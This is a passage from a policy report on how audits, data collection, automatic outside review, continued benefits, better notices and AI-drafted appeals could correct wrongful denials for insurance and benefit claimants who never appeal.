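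Kaminski and Urban describe four models for challenging a decision, which result from two choices. A law can set out the details of a challenge in advance or leave them for someone to decide later. It can also regulate only the procedure, or state what counts as a good reason to change the decision. Kaminski and Urban compare existing schemes for disputing credit card charges, removing copyrighted material from websites and removing personal information from search results.

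A patient without a lawyer can follow fixed steps more easily than she can argue about what is "reasonable." But a procedure alone would not have helped the Dutch parents. They could reach a court, where judges accepted the rule that was ruining them.

Other scholars would give people better evidence, for example by letting a claimant ask, before any lawsuit, how the program would have decided if one fact in her file had been different. Liam, the invented Robodebt recipient, could have asked what he would owe if the system used his actual fortnightly earnings. The answer would have been nothing, which would have exposed the averaging. But he would still have had to suspect an error and know what to ask.

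### Green on human oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring human supervision. Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies and software companies use faulty systems and blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistakes.

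This criticism applies most directly to the doctor who signs a denial that software has recommended. A reviewer on appeal is in a better position, because the patient has objected and may have sent new evidence. Medicare Advantage plans reverse most of the denials that people appeal, so their reviewers don't simply defer to the first decision. But a reviewer can't correct a denial that nobody appeals, and an insurer can reassure the public by pointing to its appeals process, much as it points to the doctor's signature.

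Green would move responsibility from individual reviewers to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

Applying this to appeals would reverse the usual burden of proof. An agency could not count its appeals process as a safeguard until it had shown that the process finds errors, including those that affect people who seldom complain. Michigan's unemployment agency would have had to show this before it let a program accuse people of fraud, instead of reviewing about 28,000 findings afterwards.

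Public approval may be a less reliable part of the plan than the demand for evidence, which does not depend on how many of the people harmed speak up. Voters can favor strict checks on people who claim benefits, and those whom errors would harm may be as poorly represented in a public consultation as they are among people who appeal.

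## What would correct errors for people who do not appeal?

Remedies that require a form, a phone call or a signature will miss some of the people harmed, probably including a larger share of the sick and isolated than of everyone else. Corrections that insurers and agencies make without being contacted can reach everyone harmed, including people who never noticed the error, so it makes sense to begin with those.

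### Auditing denials that nobody appealed

American unemployment insurance already has a permanent audit of denials. Since August 2001, states have drawn random samples of the claims they deny each week, and trained investigators have decided those claims again. Participation is mandatory, according to *Workers Denied* (2025), a guide from NELP, which campaigns for workers' rights.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains that each state samples 150 denials of each of three kinds: "monetary" denials, where the person had earned too little beforehand; "separation" denials, which depend on why the person left their job; and "nonseparation" denials, for reasons such as not looking for work. Investigators also gather new facts, so they can catch errors that don't show in the original file. They record each error's cause and who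 was responsible.

NELP calculates from the results that between 9 and 19 percent of all denials were improper over roughly the past decade. In 2020, 17.7 percent of monetary denials were wrong nationally, but the rate was 45 percent in New Mexico and 1 percent or less in some other places, according to NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

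The Department of Labor calculates a second rate that leaves out errors the agency had already fixed or an appeal had settled in the claimant's favor. Comparing the two rates shows how many errors the system corrects without the audit. Nobody publishes such a comparison for health insurance.

The audits have limits. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the claimant in about half of the sampled cases. And the errors they find aren't always corrected, because some states' rules make a decision final after a certain time. The program still counts a wrong denial in those cases as improper, but the claimant may get nothing.

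Michigan took part in these audits throughout the two years when its software was wrongly accusing people of fraud. The audits sample denied claims, so even if they were done well, they may have missed accusations about benefits already paid.

SNAP, the federal food assistance program, also checks refusals and terminations. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* lists fiscal year 2024 error rates of 18.4 percent in Idaho and 82.3 percent in Georgia. The rates include procedural mistakes, so they are not the shares of households wrongly refused. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report*, for example, explains that an unclear notice counts as an error in that state even if the refusal was correct. That gives the agency a reason to write clearer notices even if nobody complains.

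Medicaid has no such requirement for its private plans. Only 13 of the 37 states that HHS OIG surveyed regularly checked whether a sample of the plans' denials was medically appropriate. Several of those 13 found wrongful denials, including refusals of drug treatment and of health screening for children. HHS OIG recommended that CMS require every state to make these checks, but still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

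### How many cases an audit needs

An audit can be surprisingly small. If *p* is the share of denials that auditors expect to be wrong and *m* is the margin of error they will accept, the number of cases they need for 95 percent confidence is about

1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*².

The federal audit of 2019 denials implied that roughly 11 percent of unappealed Medicare Advantage denials were wrong. The table uses that figure and an assumed cost of $300 for a careful medical review.

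| Margin of error | Cases needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ± 5 percentage points | 150 | $45,000 |
| ± 3 percentage points | 420 | $126,000 |
| ± 1 percentage point | 3,760 | $1.1 million |

A sample of 420 unappealed denials is about as precise for an insurer with 36,000 of them as for all 3.6 million in Medicare Advantage. To compare 19 insurers, auditors would therefore need 420 cases from each, or 7,980 in all. Reviewing them would cost about $2.4 million, roughly what traditional Medicare pays for 150 nursing stays.

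Small samples often miss rare errors. A mistake that affects one unappealed denial in a thousand would harm 3,600 Medicare Advantage patients a year, but a sample of 420 has only about a one in three chance of including even one of these cases. Auditors would need another way to find those errors, such as complaints or a search for unusual patterns.

An audit sample of 420 denials would contain about 46 wrongful ones. Correcting only those would leave almost all of the estimated 400,000 wrongful denials in place. A regulator could instead charge the insurer for the errors it probably made, including those outside the sample. If an insurer has 100,000 unappealed denials and the audit finds that 11 percent were wrong, give or take 3 points, the regulator could charge it for 8,000, the low end of the range. The insurer could not reduce this charge by predicting who would appeal.

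The main objection to charging insurers for wrongful denials is that doctors disagree about what patients need. If the charge were high and the standard vague, insurers would approve care of doubtful value to avoid being charged. Auditors could count only clear errors, as HHS OIG did when it required three physicians to agree, but they would then miss some real ones.

### Correcting every similar case

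Once an audit or appeal exposes an error, the institution can search its records for other people affected by the same error. Australia did this when it refunded about 381,000 people charged under Robodebt. American auditors of health plans seldom ask for such a search.

HHS OIG's *Health Share of Oregon Did Not Always Comply* covers a Medicaid plan's denials from 2023. In 13 of the 100 sampled cases, someone without the right expertise had made the decision, which suggests about 3,500 such denials over the year. The report's four recommendations cover internal checks, notices, contact with doctors and record-keeping, but do not include a re-review by qualified people of the denials already issued.

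A Louisiana plan could have identified the people affected even more easily, by searching its hospital denials. When it refused a hospital stay, its policy was to send written notice to the provider but not to the patient, according to HHS OIG's *Louisiana Healthcare Connections Generally Complied With Federal and State Process Requirements* (2026). Judging by the audit's sample, the plan sent around 2,900 denials this way. It changed the policy in June 2023. HHS OIG made no recommendations, and the audit did not require the plan to write to the patients it had left out.

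The cost of correcting errors without appeals depends on the kind of error. Suppose an insurer's program refuses a walker to anyone who has received a cane in the past five years, and an auditor finds this rule is wrong. The insurer can pull every refusal that cites the rule, perhaps 2,000 of them, and check them at $50 each, for a total of $100,000. If reviewers instead misjudged how well 2,000 patients could climb stairs, no search will find those cases, so someone has to read all the files.

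Delay also limits what a correction can achieve. A government can refund payments on a false debt years later with interest, but a patient who needed therapy after breaking her hip in 2023 can't use it now. The insurer could repay patients who bought the care themselves and invite others to apply again if they still need it.

An insurer that must reopen thousands of cases after admitting one error has a strong reason not to admit it. It might instead settle individual appeals quietly, as the Australian government tried to do with Masterton. An outside auditor or regulator should therefore decide when a group review is necessary.

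### Medicare's plan to collect every request

Audits and group reviews depend on records of who was refused what, and why. In its reply to public comments on a new data collection, CMS acknowledged that it currently has no data on Medicare Advantage denials of specific services.

The new collection is meant to change that. CMS first made it mandatory for all plans without setting a starting year, then decided to begin with volunteers, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Shifts MA Data Collection Initiative to a Voluntary Pilot*. In a memo to plans, *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals*, Mulcahy (2025) expected the first pilot data in late 2026 and reporting by all plans in 2027.

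Under the draft specifications, plans would report their decisions every quarter, including the patient's Medicare number, diagnosis and requested service, the reason for any refusal, and whether the plan applied internal criteria. A case number would link each appeal to the original denial, so CMS could list every denial that nobody appealed. It could presumably also use the Medicare numbers to see which of those patients soon returned to hospital. Auditors could review those patients' denials first, though a return to hospital wouldn't prove that a denial was wrong.

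The draft has some important gaps:

- Plans would report whether an outside company took part in a decision, but not which company. In 2026, after the draft came out, HHS OIG recommended collecting contractor information because it had found that contractors were behind some of the high denial rates.
- For appeals about coverage, the draft does not ask who filed. It could not show whether patients or their doctors were appealing.
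- A plan that fully reverses a denial would not have to give a reason, so the data could not separate mistakes from late paperwork.
- Nothing records the use of AI. Commenters asked for this, and CMS said it would consider the idea for a future version.

CMS has also not promised to publish the data, only to consider ways of doing so.

CMS's official estimate, in its *Supporting Statement Part A*, assumes half an hour for each quarterly submission from 728 contracts, or about $145,000 a year in total, plus $300,000 for the government. Insurers told CMS that the work would require significant investment, and half an hour seems optimistic. But even if the insurers' cost were a hundred times the estimate, it would be about 28 cents for each authorization request they decided in 2024.

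Correcting errors for people who do not appeal requires someone to read their medical records, because a wrongful denial and a correct one can have identical entries in every field of the data.

### Automatic independent review

Medicare Advantage plans must send the denials they uphold on appeal to an outside reviewer, so a patient or her doctor only has to file the first appeal. Extending this rule to Medicaid and private plans would help people who start an appeal but become too tired to continue.

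In 2019, Medicare Advantage plans reversed 82 percent of the denials that people appealed, compared with 36 percent in Medicaid plans. HHS OIG suggested that automatic outside review creates a "sentinel effect": plans check their decisions more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. The outside reviewer overturned 9 percent of the cases it received from Medicare Advantage plans, which fits with the plans having already granted the strong appeals.

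The comparison does not prove that automatic review explains the difference between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans. The two programs cover different patients and services, and Medicaid plans refused 12.5 percent of requests that year, more than twice the Medicare Advantage rate. The effect on plans' quality ratings may also matter more than the review itself. Even without automatic review, UnitedHealth's Medicaid plans reverse most refusals that are appealed. A better test would track plans before and after their state introduced automatic review and compare them with similar plans in states that did not.

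The evidence that optional review reaches few people is firmer. Fourteen of the 37 states offered Medicaid patients an outside medical review in 2019. Only 5 percent of upheld denials went to outside review, and reviewers fully or partly reversed 46 percent of those.

The table applies HHS OIG's 2019 figures to 1,000 Medicaid denials. Patients who ask for a review may have stronger cases than those who don't, so the last two columns use a low and a high estimate of how many denials the reviewer would reverse.

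| | Optional review | Automatic, 9% reversed | Automatic, 46% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to the plan | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Reversed by the plan | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sent to an outside reviewer | 4 | 70 | 70 |
| Reversed by the reviewer | 2 | 6 | 32 |
| Denials that still stand | 958 | 954 | 928 |

If there is a sentinel effect, the plan would also reverse more denials itself. But automatic review does not directly help the 890 patients who never file the first appeal.

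Appeals can help people who do not appeal if someone studies the results. One state told HHS OIG that outside reviews had let it address plans' medical criteria that often led to reversals. Correcting those criteria helps later patients whether or not they appeal.

States without outside review mostly cited limited resources or thought the existing process was good enough, but the cost looks manageable. The plans that HHS OIG studied upheld about 155,000 denials on appeal in 2019. At an assumed $500 per review, sending them all to outside reviewers would cost $77 million, or about $2.60 a year for each person in those plans.

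### Keeping benefits going during an appeal

Delay harms a patient less if her care continues until someone decides the appeal. The Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer a hearing before it stops a person's welfare payments. Under a similar Medicaid protection, a patient whose plan cuts care it had already approved can generally keep that care during the appeal if she asks within ten days of the notice.

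She may have to repay the cost of the care if she loses the appeal. If the care costs $400 a day and the appeal takes 15 days, she could owe $6,000. If she thinks she has a 50 percent chance of winning, her expected cost is $3,000, which could easily frighten a poor patient with a good case into giving up. If the plan could not recover the money, she would not face this risk, and the plan would have a reason to decide in five days instead of 15.

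Free continued care would also lead people with no chance of winning to appeal, since they would get two more weeks of care. Fast decisions limit the cost of that care. Medicare's rule for hospital patients combines continued coverage with a quick decision, and Mrs. Kemp would benefit from the same rule in a nursing facility.

Continued benefits can't help someone whose plan refuses care before it starts. But for care already under way, the law could require the plan to keep paying until an outside reviewer agreed that the care should end, without the patient having to do anything.

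### Notices, advisers and lawyers

Clearer notices are cheap, and many people who don't appeal are unsure whether they can. A notice could state the fact that decided the case, such as "your therapist wrote on May 3 that you can climb stairs," which Mrs. Kemp would know to be false. But the error would still go uncorrected unless she opened the letter and acted on it.

Patients can often get more information than the notice contains by requesting the insurer's claim file, which may include case notes and recordings of phone calls. ProPublica's free *Claim File Helper* writes the request for them. Some patients found notes linking their denial to a cost-cutting program, and others used recordings to show that company staff had made an error. These are successes people reported to journalists, so they don't show how often a file helps.

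Patients can call consumer assistance programs, whose staff explain patients' rights and help with disputes. The Affordable Care Act gave states grants for these programs, which recovered more than $18 million for patients in their first year, according to the Commonwealth Fund. Federal funding has since ended, but 31 states and the District of Columbia still have programs. Connecticut's recovered $4.3 million in 2021.

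Those sums are hard to interpret because some patients would have recovered money without help, and neither total includes the value of care that a program got approved in advance. The programs also depend on people calling them, so they may mostly serve patients who already suspect a mistake. A state could instead have insurers send it their denials of expensive care, so that staff could call the patients.

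Lawyers matter most at formal hearings. A Medicaid patient who wants a state hearing has to gather evidence, present her case to an official and wait up to 90 days. HHS OIG found that patients took only 2 percent of upheld denials to a state hearing in 2019, though they won at least part of what they wanted in 38 percent of those hearings. Free representation would make hearings more manageable, but a lawyer's time can cost more than the care in dispute. The same money helps more people when a lawyer challenges a rule that affects many of them, as legal aid lawyers did in Australia and Arkansas.

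### Help with property tax protests in Dallas

People who look for help with an appeal are already more determined, so records of who gets help can't show whether the help makes people appeal. Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner avoided this problem with a field experiment in Dallas. They offered some homeowners help with protesting their property tax and compared them with similar owners who did not get the offer. The help led more owners to protest.

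This is good evidence that the effort of filing stops some people who would otherwise appeal, and it supports sending help to people before they ask for it. But homeowners are mostly healthy and have months to think about a tax bill, while a hospital patient may have only until noon the next day to appeal.

An increase in appeals can also widen the gap between groups. If a letter raised the protest rate from 30 to 40 percent among owners of expensive homes and from 10 to 15 percent among owners of cheap ones, both groups would gain, but the gap between them would grow from 20 to 25 percentage points. This could easily happen, since owners of cheap homes have less money at stake. To narrow the gap, a county would have to offer more help to owners of cheap homes or correct their assessments itself.

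### Appeals written with AI

AI tools can now do much of the writing in an appeal. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026), published in *TIME*, presents them as a way for patients to fight back against insurers that use AI themselves. A patient uploads the denial letter, and the software explains it and drafts a reply.

Such a tool can also draw on earlier decisions. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, a patient advocacy newsletter, gives the example of an insurer that requires an X-ray before an MRI. If a California regulator has overturned a similar refusal, the software can reuse the reasoning from that ruling, which few patients would have found by themselves.

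GetMyYes' *Health Insurance Appeal Help, Step by Step* offers a free plain-English explanation of a denial and a full set of appeal documents for only $5 or $20. The customer has to check and send the documents. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, and they are not evidence that its customers win more often.

No independent study seems to have examined that question. The newsletter reports that patients win about 35 percent of appeals against Affordable Care Act plans and over 80 percent against Medicare Advantage plans, but those rates cover appeals in general. People who use AI may also differ from other patients, so a fair test would offer the tool to a random half of patients who receive a denial. It would then compare the number of appeals and reversals in the two halves.

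The tools' possible effect on the decision to appeal is easier to work out. For the patient with the $400 bill, eight hours of work at $20 an hour was justified only if she believed she had at least a 40 percent chance of winning. If a $5 tool cuts the work to two hours, her cost falls from $160 to $45, and a chance of about 11 percent is enough. She thought her chance was 20 percent, so with the tool she would appeal.

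So will some people who really do have only a 12 percent chance. The tool lowers the cost for strong and weak cases alike.

Whether AI narrows the gap between patients who appeal and those who don't depends on who uses it. A confused patient who lives alone will not upload a photo of her denial letter, and neither will someone who thinks the insurer was right. If only confident patients use the tools, the gap will grow. But a hospital could use software to draft an appeal for every denial it receives and have a doctor check each one. The patient would then have to do little more than agree, and hospitals with few staff might gain the most.

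Software can misread a patient's record or cite a study that doesn't support her case, and she may not notice. She also has to trust a company with her medical history. GetMyYes says it doesn't use customers' files to train AI and normally deletes guests' uploads within a day, but she has no practical way to check.

### When insurers answer with AI

Insurers can use the same technology to read appeals and draft replies. This could help patients if the software detected that a new document met the plan's criteria and approved the care at once. But a program that applies the same criteria as the one behind the denial will tend to reach the same answer, so the patient would get another refusal, written faster and more fluently.

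Suppose an insurer's reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 appeals, and AI tools then triple the number of appeals. With the same staff, each appeal gets ten minutes, so a patient who would have won after a careful reading may now lose. If the insurer uses software to keep up, reviewers may come to rely on its summaries, and software will in effect decide some appeals that other software wrote.

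When a letter took a doctor an afternoon to write, the insurer could infer that the doctor thought the case was strong. It can infer much less once anyone can produce such a letter in minutes. Reviewers will then have to rely more on test results and therapy notes, which will probably help patients with good records and hurt those without them.

Rules could limit the damage by requiring a clinician who did not make the first decision to read the underlying record. Medicare's planned data would show whether a physician reviewed a coverage appeal, but not how long the review took or what software the physician used.

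### Would more appeals swamp the system?

Insurers could reasonably object that they can't handle an appeal against every denial. If people had appealed every Medicare Advantage denial in 2024, plans would have had 3.6 million more appeals to decide. Deciding them would cost about $730 million at an assumed $200 each, or about $20 for each of the program's roughly 36 million members.

The care itself could cost more. Suppose it averages $1,000 per denial. If plans reversed only the 11 percent of unappealed denials that the 2019 audit suggests were wrong, the extra care would cost about $11 per member. If they reversed unappealed denials at the same rate as they now reverse appealed ones, it would cost about $80. Someone would have to pay for this through premiums, taxes or reduced benefits.

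Part of that expense is care that plans already owe their members, so avoiding it by discouraging appeals is not a real saving. But handling appeals is also expensive, which is a good reason not to rely on everyone appealing. An audit of 7,980 denials would cost about $2.4 million under the earlier assumptions and could expose the same faulty rules.

Supporters of easier appeals can reply that the flood of appeals would not last, because insurers would stop issuing denials they expected to be overturned. That should happen if losing appeals is expensive, but so far there is little sign of it in Medicare Advantage. Between 2019 and 2024, people appealed a growing share of denials and insurers kept losing most appeals, yet the share of requests that insurers denied rose from 5.7 to 7.7 percent. Other things changed in those years, but losing an appeal costs an insurer too little to give it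 much reason to deny fewer requests.

The reply also assumes that people mainly appeal denials that are wrong. An insurer might issue 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong, and then improve its reviews so that it issues 850, 50 of them wrong. Appeals would fall by 75 percent if every wrongly denied patient appealed and no one else did, but by only 15 percent if software appealed every denial.

Insurers can reduce appeals more reliably by requiring fewer authorizations. At least ten states have "gold card" rules, which exempt doctors whose requests insurers nearly always approve, according to the Commonwealth Fund. A doctor with a 95 percent approval rate would no longer need permission, so the 5 percent of her patients who used to be refused would have nothing to appeal. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so insurers would pay for some unnecessary care. Gold cards also help only patients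 whose doctors qualify, and doctors who treat complicated conditions may find it harder to qualify.
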